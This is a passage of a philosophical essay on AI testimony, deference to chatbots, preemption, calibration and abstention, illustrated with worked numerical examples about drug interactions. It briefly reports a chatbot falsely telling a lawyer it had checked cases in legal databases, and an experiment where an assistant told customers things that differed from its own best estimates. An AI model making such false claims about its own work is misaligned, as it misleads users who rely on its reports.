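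Williams and Bayne also take four objections seriously. First, assertion may require understanding one's words. Second, it may require being able to believe what one says and to intend to speak. Third, it may require thinking about other minds, since on Paul Grice's influential account a speaker intends the hearer to believe something, to notice this intention, and to believe partly because she has noticed it. Fourth, assertion has norms, which may have to apply to the speaker in a way they don't apply to a machine.

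The objection from norms is the most developed. In Butlin and Viebahn (2025), *AI assertion*, something can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and if those it deals with can sanction it. They think some fine-tuned models may pass the first test, but that current models fail the second. According to Williams and Bayne, a sanction in this sense has three parts:

- People keep track of how credible the speaker is.
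- The speaker is sensitive to this.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People keep track of chatbots' credibility, and training on human ratings makes models at least somewhat sensitive to it. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a current chatbot, since it could probably be bad only for something that is conscious or cares about something. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting mistakes. After enough complaints, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism, but it still doesn't seem to assert anything.

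*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that language models cannot assert anything because they lack the ability to be cooperative speakers. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a sentence has literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Even if they are right, the woman who reads "safe together" still comes to believe something definite, and the output may still be a good sign that her belief is true, just as tree rings are a good sign of a tree's age without meaning anything in a language.

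Perhaps somebody else is asserting something *through* the chatbot. Philip Nickel compares such cases to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for what she says. The comparison works for a hospital chatbot that gives visiting hours supplied by the hospital. But when a general chatbot answers a question about two medicines that nobody at the company has considered, nobody is obviously in the father's position. Williams and Bayne therefore reject this account and suggest that chatbots make *proto-assertions*, an idea they take from how children come to assert things. They treat chatbots as borderline cases.

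It seems reasonable to describe current chatbots' answers as borderline assertions, but that doesn't tell the woman whether the answer she received is worth believing. Her position changes more if a pharmacist reads the answer, checks it and repeats it to her, because she then has ordinary testimony from the pharmacist.

### New categories and an old model

Freiman and Miller called the outputs of talking machines "quasi-testimony". They pointed out that machines could not understand puns or cynicism and missed small errors that any person would notice. Those differences have since largely disappeared. Their more lasting idea is "quasi-trust". People expect a talking machine to be right in the sense that it *ought* to be, whereas merely relying on it means predicting from its record that it will be.

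Freiman later proposed a separate category, *technology-based belief*, for beliefs formed from the ordinary-language output of a non-human source. He also describes such outputs as *AI-testimony* if they state something, no other human is directly involved in producing and delivering them, and receiving them feels like hearing from a person. This approach has the advantage of keeping the ordinary concept of testimony, with its ties to intention and responsibility, while still letting philosophers examine the content of a machine's output and who built the machine. Iizuka objects that Freiman says nothing substantial about when a technology-based belief is justified. This is a serious gap, since people distinguish sources of belief largely to work out when beliefs are justified.

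Iizuka would classify the belief by how the user takes the output. She regards the chatbot as a testifier if she takes its output at face value, and as an instrument if she interprets the output and draws her own conclusion. People can treat one another as instruments too. A man whose friend always underestimates journey times may hear "twenty minutes" and conclude that the trip will take thirty. The woman does much the same if she treats a chatbot's "safe" as a reason to check the leaflet for warnings, expecting to find none.

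This proposal usefully describes something a user controls, and it shows that one person can use the same chatbot in both ways within a minute. But regarding a source as a testifier doesn't give it a testifier's qualities, so the proposal cannot settle whether taking an answer at face value is justified.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) defends the testimonial approach more directly. People trust AI systems more on some subjects than on others and adjust their trust to the system's record. The paper regards this as adjusting a speaker's credibility, and argues that people who do so need a principled reason to then dismiss everything a model outputs about its own inner states. The demand for consistency is fair, but the adjustment doesn't show that people are treating the output as testimony, because they also adjust their trust in instruments, which don't testify. Someone might trust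 her kitchen scales to weigh flour but not a pinch of saffron.

Bell avoids new categories by reasoning about a model *as if* it were a human testifier, an approach that relies on Mary Hesse's work on analogies in science. A physicist who models gas molecules as billiard balls uses what the two have in common, such as motion and collisions, and ignores what they don't, such as colour. The physicist has to find out whether other features carry over. Bell's proposal is the most useful of these for someone with a question to settle, because they can start from what people already know about judging informants. How useful it is depends on how well they know where models differ from human testifiers.

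### Accountability and answers to challenges

People can hold a pharmacist to account for a careless answer. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that people who publicly assert something should stake some reputation on it. The philosopher Annette Baier similarly argued that people can betray our trust, while things can only disappoint us.

Some of this may not affect whether a belief is *justified*. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", because nobody is making a statement. But she accepts that a traveller doesn't lose her basis for believing an announcement just by learning that the voice is automated. Butlin and Viebahn's three conditions can be divided in the same way. If people track a chatbot's mistakes and its developers correct them, its answers should become more accurate, which affects whether the woman should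 believe them. Whether the chatbot minds losing credibility affects only blame, unless minding would make it more careful.

Blame still matters to someone who has been harmed. In 2023, a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court cases invented by ChatGPT, holding them responsible even though their false beliefs came from the chatbot.

P.D. Magnus (2025) recounts in *On trusting chatbots* that one of the lawyers asked the chatbot whether the cases were real. It replied that it had checked them in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting. Many current chatbots can search, so a similar reply might now be true, and the user can often open the page to check. The case still shows that a chatbot's answer to a challenge can have the same faults as its original answer.

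Challenging a source helps if it defends its true answers more often than its false ones. Suppose a model is right about 85% of drug pairs and the woman asks, "Are you sure?" If it defends 90% of its true answers but only 30% of its false ones, an answer it defends is about 94% likely to be true, and one it withdraws about 45%. If it withdraws true and false answers at the same rate, she learns nothing from asking. So the ability to answer challenges affects justification, but researchers have to measure how well a model's defences separate true answers from false ones. A pharmacist's defence has the same limitation, although most people have much more practice at judging when a person is bluffing.

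### Signs that a source is incompetent

Magnus argues that our usual ways of judging an unfamiliar source fail with chatbots. He considers five: the source's standing, its style, the plausibility of what it says, its answers to questions we can already answer, and its agreement with other sources.

Magnus's argument about standing is his weakest. He holds that a chatbot has only a model of what people say, with no independent connection to the world, and so couldn't be an authority on anything. He considers an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on records of Othello games and found that it represented the state of the board internally, but he replies that a chatbot's picture of a game would still be part of its model of discourse. A representation can be accurate even if it is part of a model of discourse, though, and even a thermometer can have a deserved reputation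 for accuracy. Test results can give a model some standing on the questions they cover.

He is much more convincing about style. People who can write like a physicist have usually picked up some physics along the way, so their fluency is a fair sign of competence. A language model learns to write like an expert whether or not it has the facts right, so its fluency loses most of its value as a sign. This matters more for the woman than it would for an expert, who can ignore the style and check the content.

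According to Magnus, we can reject a chatbot's answer because it is implausible, but we shouldn't accept one just because it is plausible. He asked ChatGPT about an idea called the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, and it replied that the idea was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can reject that without knowing any philosophy, because two of the names don't match. But when a person tells us something plausible, we also rely on her to say when she is guessing, and Magnus thinks that chatbots don't distinguish guesses from other claims. Developers have since trained some models to admit what they don't know, so this may now be less true, but how much less has to be measured.

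The fourth method is to ask a source questions we can already answer, and to trust it on other questions if it does well. (Magnus calls this "calibration", but he doesn't mean matching confidence to accuracy.) This usually works with a human expert, because it would be a coincidence if her knowledge ran out exactly where ours does. But ChatGPT could give Magnus a good account of inductive risk, which is widely discussed, and a terrible account of a closely related thesis that only a handful of papers mention.

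We should expect this coincidence with a language model, because laypeople mostly know facts about medicines that many people have written about, and models do best on those facts. If the woman tests a chatbot with questions about paracetamol, it will probably do well, and she will probably overestimate how good it is on a rare pair of medicines.

Iizuka offers a simple model of what such signs are worth. Let *a* be the share of a chatbot's answers that are true, and *b* the chance that the user judges a given answer correctly, whether it is true or false. If she believes only the answers she judges to be true, the share of her resulting beliefs that are true is

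*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

With a mediocre chatbot (*a* = 0.6) and a very discerning user (*b* = 0.9), this comes to 93%. Iizuka doesn't claim that real users are so discerning, and notes that people who unconsciously treat a program as a person may apply the wrong filter. If Magnus is right about the signs, a layperson's *b* may be close to 0.5. At that value, the result equals *a*, so she is no better off than if she had believed everything. If she believes fluent errors more often than not, so that *b* is 0.4, only half her beliefs will be true, and she would do better not to filter.

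Signs of incompetence therefore matter a great deal to justification. A user isn't to blame if she can't detect them, but she then needs another reason to think the answer is true.

### Ten answers and one witness

Magnus's last method is to consult several sources and believe what they agree on. He says that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once.

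A model usually has some randomness in how it picks its words, so its answers may vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Suppose an error in its training text makes it answer "safe" about nine times in ten when asked about two medicines that are in fact dangerous together. Asking it ten times shows how strongly it leans towards "safe", but the same error influences all ten answers. If the answers split evenly, the person asking does learn that they shouldn't rely on any one of them.

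Two different models may also share their errors, because developers train them on much of the same text and often refine them in similar ways. Two chatbots that search the web may find the same mistaken page. The less often two models are wrong together, the stronger the evidence their agreement provides. For example, two models might each be right on 80% of yes-or-no questions about drug pairs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 4% of questions, and an answer they agree on is about 94% likely to be true. If both are wrong on 15% of questions, that likelihood falls to about 83%, barely above the 80% for one model alone.

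Researchers can measure this by giving two models the same test and checking whether both get the same questions wrong more often than chance would predict. On a multiple-choice test, they can also compare which wrong answers the models choose. With four options and errors spread evenly, two independent models that are both wrong would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time. A much higher rate would suggest a common cause. Separate accuracy scores don't show whether the models make the same errors, so even if both scores are excellent, one model's answer could add very little evidence to the other's.

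Independence matters only to justification. Nobody is to blame for two models having learned from the same page, and independence doesn't affect whether an answer is testimony. Magnus asks why someone who will consult traditional sources anyway should consult a chatbot at all. One reason is that it can tell the woman what to look for in the leaflet, which may be long and hard to read. The leaflet can then be a second source of evidence, and so can a pharmacist who looks the two medicines up in a reference work. A pharmacist who just asks the same chatbot and repeats its answer gives her real testimony and somebody to hold responsible, but almost no new evidence that the medicines are safe together.

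## Should a model's answer replace the user's own reasons?

Agreement between two sources is stronger evidence when they make different mistakes, and a user's own judgment can be one of those sources. Suppose the woman already has an opinion about her two medicines, from leaflets and from years of taking one of them. A chatbot with an excellent record then gives its answer. According to Zagzebski's preemption thesis, once she accepts the chatbot as an authority, its answer replaces her own reasons on both sides of the question. On the rival total evidence view, she should weigh the answer as a strong reason alongside her own.

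### The track-record argument

Zagzebski takes her main argument from Joseph Raz, who imagines an investor deciding whether to sell shares. All the investor knows about a financial expert is that she makes the right decision more often than he does. If he always follows her, he will make as few mistakes as she does. If he weighs her judgment against his own and sometimes follows his own, he will do better than he would alone but worse than if he always followed her. Zagzebski thinks the same holds for beliefs.

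An invented example shows how the argument works. A model is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions about pairs of drugs, a user is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 questions, both should be right on 760, only the model on 190, only the user on 40, and neither on 10. If the user always follows the model, she can expect to get 950 right. If she instead chooses her own answer in one disagreement out of ten, she can expect to gain 4 right answers and lose 19, for a total of 935.

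So Raz's advice is good for this user, but her own opinion is still evidence about whether the model is right. She and the model agree on 770 questions, and their shared answer is right on 760 of them (98.7%). They disagree on 230, and the model is right on 190 of those (82.6%). The odds that the model's answer is right start at 19 to 1. Because she is four times as likely to agree with a right answer as with a wrong one, her agreement raises the odds to 76 to 1 and her disagreement lowers them to 4.75 to 1. When they disagree, the model's answer is still more likely to be right than hers, as long as the model is more reliable than she is.

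Preemption therefore always selects the better answer, but it discards the evidence her own opinion provides about how confident she should be. That hardly matters in a quiz. If she is about to swallow the tablets, she might reasonably go ahead with a 98.7% chance of being right. At 82.6%, she has more than one chance in six of being wrong and would do well to phone the pharmacist first.

### When overriding the model pays

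Raz's investor knows only that the expert is right more often than he is. A user may know more, because some wrong answers look wrong. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and the user flags only the answers that strike her as badly mistaken. She flags 30 of the 50 errors (60%) and 19 of the 950 correct answers (2%). If she looks into those 49 and gets 80% of them right, she will have about 39 right answers where the model had 19. Her total rises from 950 to about 970, or 97%.

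Overriding the model helps only when the user is more accurate than it is on the answers she flags, whichever of them is more accurate overall. If the user in the first example had flagged every disagreement, she would have caught 40 of the model's 50 errors but also flagged 190 correct answers, so the model would have been right on 83% of the answers she flagged. Overriding can also lower the total of a user who flags few correct answers. If she flags 2% of the correct answers and only 10% of the errors, she has 24 flagged answers, and the model is right on 19 of them. If she gets 60% of the 24 right, overriding the model lowers her total from 950 to about 945.

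Jennifer Lackey, a leading critic of preemption, has suggested a policy of this kind, in which one adopts the authority's view unless one is sure it is wrong. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, replies that being sure is different from being likely to be right, and that laypeople are often sure precisely because they know so little. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, makes a similar point with the well-known Monty Hall puzzle. A car is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, and the host opens a different one that he knows has no car behind it, then offers the player a switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, but in studies about 85% of people keep their first choice, and many of them would flag the right answer as an obvious mistake.

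A user's sense that something is wrong therefore deserves about as much trust as its track record supports, and few people keep such a record. A pharmacist can learn how reliable her doubts about a model's answers are by noting them and later looking up whether they were correct. The woman asks about a new pair of medicines perhaps once a year, so she has no such opportunity.

### Withholding belief

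Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts that people should often believe preemptively but thinks the track-record argument fails to show it. Raz's investor can sell or not sell, and if he makes no decision he keeps the shares. Someone wondering what to believe can also suspend judgment. If she does so in some of the cases where she and the expert disagree, her error rate can be lower than if she relied only on her own judgment or only on the expert's.

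The first example supports this. In the last row of the table, the model declines to answer 100 questions, including 40 that it would have got wrong.

| What the user does over 1,000 questions | True beliefs | False beliefs | No belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 950 | 50 | 0 |
| Suspends judgment whenever she disagrees with it | 760 | 10 | 230 |
| Always follows a model that declines 100 questions | 890 | 10 | 100 |

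Keren's policy cuts the false beliefs from 50 to 10, but it also removes 190 true ones. Croce objects to that loss in *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*. If gaining a truth and avoiding a falsehood matter equally, the user does better overall by following the authority. With these numbers, suspending judgment is better only if a false belief is more than 4.75 times as bad as a true one is good. Croce is surely right about quiz questions. But for a belief that two medicines are safe together, a ratio of five or more doesn't seem excessive, and the user can ask somebody else the questions she has left open.

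Zagzebski replies that the authority has three options too. She says that one should believe when the authority says to believe and withhold when it says to withhold, and that one's record will then still be better than if one had relied partly on oneself. The last row of the table supports her. A model that declines to answer the right questions leaves the user with as few false beliefs as Keren's policy does, and with 130 more true ones.

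The reply works only if the authority says "I don't know" when it should. A good pharmacist does this routinely. If a model guesses instead, its user gets the result in the first row of the table rather than the third, and Keren's objection stands.

Even a model that declines to answer at sensible times may be too cautious, or not cautious enough, for a particular user. Zagzebski grants that someone who hates falsehood more than she loves truth may reasonably withhold belief more often, so an authority's caution should match what its audience cares about. But a developer trains one model for everybody, including a student revising for a test and a mother about to give the two medicines to her child. The mother can explain what is at stake, and the model may then answer more cautiously. If it doesn't, she has good grounds to follow Keren and treat her own doubts as a reason to wait.

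Keren points out that even the argument about shares assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which isn't true of medicines. Avoiding a safe combination may leave the woman with a headache, but taking a dangerous one may put her in hospital. She could therefore agree that the model is probably right and still not take the second medicine.

Keren also thinks that a source can be better than you and still not be worth believing. In his example, Al knows that he would very probably get a question wrong and that Sue, a student, would be slightly less likely to. That doesn't justify him in believing Sue. Zagzebski conceded that her principle needs some qualification to handle this problem, but Keren complains that she doesn't supply one. He suggests that the believer must be justified in thinking that the authority has good reasons for her view. Whether a language model has reasons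 in this sense is disputed. The nearest substitute is probably a high score on similar questions, which at least shows that the model doesn't get them right by luck alone.

### Reasons the authority may lack

The user's opinion may rest on something the authority has never considered, but the track-record argument treats it as a weaker version of the authority's opinion. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot planned a long flight and calculated that he should cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him, but couldn't tell whether the instructor had found a mistake in his calculations or had never thought about them.

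Jäger's best-known objection concerns agreement. Suppose I think I see a red cardinal in a tree, and a passing ornithologist confirms it. Preemption seems to require me to stop basing my belief on what I saw, even though that was a good reason. Zagzebski replied that the ornithologist has already noticed everything I can see about the bird, so adding my reasons to hers would gain me nothing. Croce changes the example so that this reply fails. I have lost my glasses but recognize the cardinal's song, while my sister, who doesn't know the song, sees the bird clearly. Her report is better evidence than the song, but the two together are better still. Croce concludes that preemption is rational when one disagrees with an authority, or when one agrees and the authority's reasons probably include one's own.

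The woman may easily be in the position of the person who heard the song. A model has processed far more pharmacology than she ever will, but its information about her is mostly what she has typed. If she has weak kidneys and didn't mention them, she has a reason that played no part in the answer. She can correct this much more easily with a chatbot than with a flight instructor who has already taken off, because she can add the fact and ask again. If the answer is still "safe", she can no longer assume that the model lacked the information, though it may have given that information too little weight.

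Katherine Dormandy (2018), in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption or Proper Basing?*, argues that it is especially odd to discard a reason that supports the authority's view. She points out that Raz thought an authority's command replaces only the reasons against obeying it. The law is enough reason not to kill anyone, but it is surely better to refrain partly because killing is wrong. Zagzebski's version also sets aside the reasons that support the authority. Dormandy thinks this deprives "informed amateurs", who have done some research in a field that isn't wholly beyond them, of support they are entitled to for their beliefs.

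The standard reply is that keeping one's own reasons would count them twice, because the authority has already taken them into account. Dormandy answers that a true claim should have evidence outside the minds of experts, and an informed amateur can be expected to find some of it.

Each side is right about some users. In the first example, the user's agreement raised the chance that the model was right from 95% to 98.7%, but only because their errors were independent. Suppose she had learned everything she knows from the same articles the model was trained on, and so agrees with 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Her agreement then leaves the chance at 95%, and counting it as extra support would be double counting. Most users presumably fall between these two cases.

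Several critics doubt that anyone can keep a good reason in mind while no longer basing a belief on it. Zagzebski says that preemption, or replacing a reason, doesn't mean ignoring it, and she agrees that the psychology needs closer study. She adds that if preemption were both impossible and essential to obeying an authority, nobody could obey one.

Jäger's other objection, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), is that a good authority often does something better than replacing our reasons. He calls such an authority "Socratic". A good teacher wants pupils to see which of their own reasons were good, which weren't, and how they fit together, rather than drop them and copy down the answer. Zagzebski stresses in her response that preemption gives the best record of true beliefs, but that is a fair answer only for someone who wants true beliefs rather than understanding.

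Grundmann suggests that a layperson first accept the expert's answer, and then practise reasoning about the subject without yet relying on the results. Once her reasoning regularly leads to the expert's answers, she can start to trust it. A chatbot suits this method well because it will keep answering "why?" for as long as the user asks.

### Outrageous answers and closed minds

In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), Lackey argues that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them, and concludes that they should never believe preemptively. She has especially stressed the problem of outrageous answers. If a doctor's word has replaced all of a patient's reasons about medicine, the patient seems to have no reason left to reject advice to take 4,000 pills.

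Zagzebski answers that the patient can withdraw the judgment that the doctor is an authority. Grundmann, who agrees with her about preemption, thinks this answer fails because a replaced reason has no weight, so it can't outweigh what replaced it. A factory visitor who has learned that red lamps are shining on the widgets can't refute this by looking again and finding that the widgets still look very red. Similarly, the patient can't reject the doctor's authority on the basis of beliefs about medicine that the doctor's word has replaced.

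Grundmann's own solution is that an authority's judgment should replace only the reasons that fall within the authority's field. The patient can still use what she knows about other people, logic and other subjects. She has never heard of anyone taking 4,000 pills, which suggests that other doctors would disagree with hers. Similarly, if a calculator shows that 2 + 2 = 5, its owner can rely on every textbook she has ever seen. He accepts that this won't always work, because a patient in an isolated community with no access to other medical opinion might rationally follow the doctor's advice.

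That is a lot to accept, but a chatbot user is seldom so isolated. The danger is greater for someone who gets nearly all her information from one chatbot, since she has little independent evidence of what other experts think. For most users, errors that look ordinary are a bigger problem than outrageous answers. Neither Lackey's patient nor Grundmann's would find anything to object to in a model's false answer that two common medicines are safe together.

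Lackey describes doctors who used their standing to abuse patients while assuring them that the examination was normal. She argues that preemption would require a patient to believe this assurance. Hexsel replies that preemption applies only when someone learns what the authority *believes*, and these doctors didn't believe what they said. Hexsel adds that what was happening gave the patient reason to doubt the doctor's honesty. The distinction between what an authority says and believes also matters for chatbots. In the imaginary shop experiment, the assistant's claims to customers differed from its own multiple-choice answers, so a customer who read that a product had a feature had not learned the model's best estimate. She also had no warning signs like those Hexsel's patient had.

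The objection that should trouble Zagzebski most comes from within virtue epistemology. Sarah Wright, in *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016), argues that preemption makes people closed-minded towards themselves, and that this extreme reaction is closer to vice than to virtue. Zagzebski's own virtuous person stays alert to any sign that something is wrong even when looking at a white wall, and it would be strange if she stopped doing so as soon as an authority spoke.

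Zagzebski can answer that the woman's old dizzy spell is still a reason to check, even though it is set aside on the question of safety. This is a good answer if the woman does check, and changes her mind when the check goes against the model. It also makes preemption much milder than it first sounded, because the dizzy spell can still influence what she ends up believing by leading her to ask a pharmacist.

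### Preemption as a defeater

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption Through Undercutting Defeat*, defend a limited form of preemption without relying on track records. As Hexsel reconstructs it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A layperson has good reason to think that an expert is better than she is at both collecting the relevant evidence and weighing it.
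2. If she gives her own evidence any weight besides the expert's view, her confidence will end up at least slightly different from the expert's.
3. She has good reason to think that the expert's degree of confidence is the more accurate one.
4. So it would be irrational to move away from it, and she should leave her own evidence out.

The expert's view is thus an undercutting defeater, like the news about the red lamps. This defence is appealing partly because most philosophers already accept such defeaters.

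Lackey objects to the second step, arguing that a layperson could give her own evidence some weight and still reach the expert's conclusion every time, as long as she gave the expert's view much more weight. Hexsel answers that this is true of plain belief but not of degrees of confidence, because even a small extra reason should change how confident she is.

Grundmann adds three conditions. The expert's view replaces the layperson's reasons only if she has no reason to believe that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on something outside the field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational response. The first condition covers the examples of the weak kidneys and the cardinal's song.

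The defence is much more plausible than the original thesis, but it has two weaknesses when the expert is a chatbot. It requires the user to adopt the expert's degree of confidence, and a chatbot that writes "these are safe together" hasn't given one. Even if the chatbot adds a percentage, someone has to check whether its percentages match how often it is right.

The other weakness is that an expert who has seen all of a layperson's evidence can still make a mistake. If two people separately add up a restaurant bill and get the same total, both can be more confident in it, even though they used the same figures. Grundmann partly concedes this. He says that if 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time did a calculation independently and all agreed, their answer would outweigh that of an expert who is right 90% of the time. But if the answers of 1,000 strangers count,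 it is hard to see why the layperson's own answer should count for nothing. It should count for very little if the layperson is barely more reliable than a coin toss, but for the user who is right 80% of the time, it made the difference between 82.6% and 98.7%.

### Deferring by default

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this debate to machines. Lange uses the term "AI Preemptionism" for the view that an artificial authority's output should replace a user's own reasons, and sees its appeal. In narrow fields, some systems beat human experts, don't get tired and can improve quickly, so the track-record argument seems even stronger for them than for people.

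Lange thinks the usual objections get stronger too. An impressive record may lead users to assume that a system has already considered everything they know. A system that also shapes what they read can entrench its own mistakes. And a doctor who sets aside her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained output has no other reasoning to replace it. Lange adds that such systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that could alert users to a failure. This is truer of a program that labels scans than of a current chatbot, which can express doubt and explain itself at length. But a model's doubts and explanations don't always reflect how it got its answer, so users can't always rely on them to recognize a failure.

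The alternative is a total evidence view, on which an AI system's output is one reason among the user's others. In practice, the user should suspend or reconsider her deference if any of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it.
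- The user has a reason of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, she defers.

That last instruction brings Lange very close to the view he opposes. Grundmann also limits an expert's authority to the expert's field, counts other experts' disagreement, and lets a layperson use evidence the expert lacks. Independent proof that a source keeps making mistakes would undermine its claim to expertise. If none of the four conditions holds but the woman looks at the same facts the model used and reaches the opposite conclusion, she should defer under both Lange's rule and limited preemption.

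The two views now differ mostly in how confident the user should be. If an output is one reason among others, a user who agrees with it can be surer than the output alone would make her, and one who disagrees should be less sure even when she defers. Limited preemption keeps her at the model's level of confidence in both cases. Lange's definition therefore preserves the information in the first numerical example, although the four conditions don't specify how to use it. They also don't mention a user's strong sense that an answer is wrong. If she had tested that sense and found that it catches 60% of errors with few false alarms, it would presumably count as evidence of error under the second condition. Grundmann could hardly object, since the user's record would be evidence about her reliability, not about the medicines.

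Lange claims that this approach also keeps people's skills from declining and gives them a reason to stay in control that doesn't depend on ethics or politics. But limited preemption requires a user to watch for nearly the same warning signs, so it could have much the same benefits. Under either policy, a pharmacist who defers to a good model for years will get little practice at working out drug interactions.

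Lange thinks that few current systems qualify for deference. A system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks, and some way for users to notice when one of the four conditions applies. Medical imaging tools that have gone through rigorous clinical trials come close. A general chatbot has no single field, so the woman would need to know how well it does on questions about drug interactions in particular. If nobody has tested that, neither Lange nor Grundmann gives her grounds to defer.

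If somebody has, and the results are good, she can still make some use of her own opinion, provided she forms it before she reads the answer. After reading a fluent explanation of why the two medicines are safe together, she may well agree with it, but her agreement will then be very weak evidence that the answer is right.

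## How reliable a model is on a given question, and whether its confidence shows it

Whichever view of deference is correct, the woman needs to know how often the model is right on questions like hers, so she has to decide which questions count as similar. Her question is about medicine, about how two drugs interact, and perhaps about a drug that few people take. Her wording may also hint at the answer she wants.

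### Which questions count as similar

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 questions and it gets 940 right. Of the 1,000 questions, 100 are about drug interactions, and the model gets 90 of those right. It answers 78 of the 80 questions about common drugs correctly, but only 12 of the 20 about rare ones. An answer about a rare drug therefore comes from a source that is 94%, 90% or 60% reliable, depending on how broadly one describes the source.

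This is the reference class problem, which is closely related to the generality problem that Goldman left open. The woman's aim is more modest than Goldman's, because she only wants the best available estimate of the chance that this answer is true. If she knew only that her question resembled the test as a whole, 94% would be a sensible estimate. But she knows that one of her medicines is rare, which undercuts the support that the overall score gave that estimate.

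A common rule, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But narrow classes usually have poor statistics. With 12 right out of 20, the model's true rate on rare drugs could easily be anywhere from 39% to 78%, while its overall rate of 94% is accurate to within about two points. She should still prefer the rare-drug figure, despite its imprecision, because even 78% is far below 94%.

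An overall score also depends on which questions the tester included. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests factual recall in six fields, including health and law. For *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, the company dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed. In an earlier round, models from three laboratories led in the six fields, so the overall leader might not have been the best model for a particular user's subject.

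The narrowest class is a single question asked repeatedly in the same words. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, repeats easy questions such as school arithmetic. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, answering correctly every time on just over 92% of the sets of easy questions. When one correct answer in several attempts was enough, the top twelve models all scored at least 99.3%.

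A single answer is more dependable than the strict score suggests. A model with a 99% chance of being right on each independent attempt will get ten in a row right only about 90% of the time. But the gap between the two scores shows that a model able to answer a question can still get it wrong when asked only once.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model could make up for some of this by giving each answer its own level of confidence, but only if that confidence was related to the truth in the right way. There are two relations to consider.

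Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster, an example they take from the statistician A. P. Dawid. She is calibrated if it rains on 10% of the days when she says 10%, on 70% of the days when she says 70%, and so on for every figure she uses. To measure departures from this, researchers usually sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

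ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in a bin and *N* is the total number of answers. ECE stands for *expected calibration error*, and a score of 0 means perfect calibration.

In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who said "30%" every morning would have a calibration error of 0. Her forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella, because they don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. For a model, discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means the confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

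Three invented models each answer the same 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A always reports 80% confidence. Model B reports about 96% on 70 questions, of which it gets 67 right, and about 43% on the other 30, of which it gets 13 right. Model C gives the same answers as B but reports 99% where B reports 96%, and 90% where B reports 43%. The table also gives each model's *Brier score*, the average squared difference between its confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A lower score is better.

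| | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Errors found by checking 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 6 of 20 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 17 of 20 |
| Model C | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 17 of 20 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's confidence shows the user which answers to check. If she has time to look up 30 answers, she can choose B's low-confidence ones and find 17 of its 20 errors. With A, she has to pick 30 at random and can expect to find 6.

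C is badly overconfident, and someone who took its "90%" literally would be wrong more often than right. But a user who had seen its record could learn to read "90%" as 43%, and C would then be as useful to her as B. A gives the same figure for every answer, so reinterpreting that figure cannot separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Poor calibration is therefore easier to correct than poor discrimination, if someone has kept a record of how often the model was right.

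The reference class problem applies to confidence too. Suppose the model in the first example reports 90% confidence on all 100 drug questions and gets 90 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated on drug interactions overall, but it is right on 97.5% of the questions about common drugs and 60% of those about rare ones. If the woman's medicine is rare, 90% confidence is far too high for her question.

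### When a model should decline to answer

Confidence is most useful if it affects whether the model answers at all. Because ordinary grading rewards guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, as part of the question, that it should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A right answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs

*t* / (1 − *t*) points.

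At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, which is above zero only when *p* is more than 0.75. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty rises to 9 points. At a threshold of 0, there is no penalty, as in ordinary grading.

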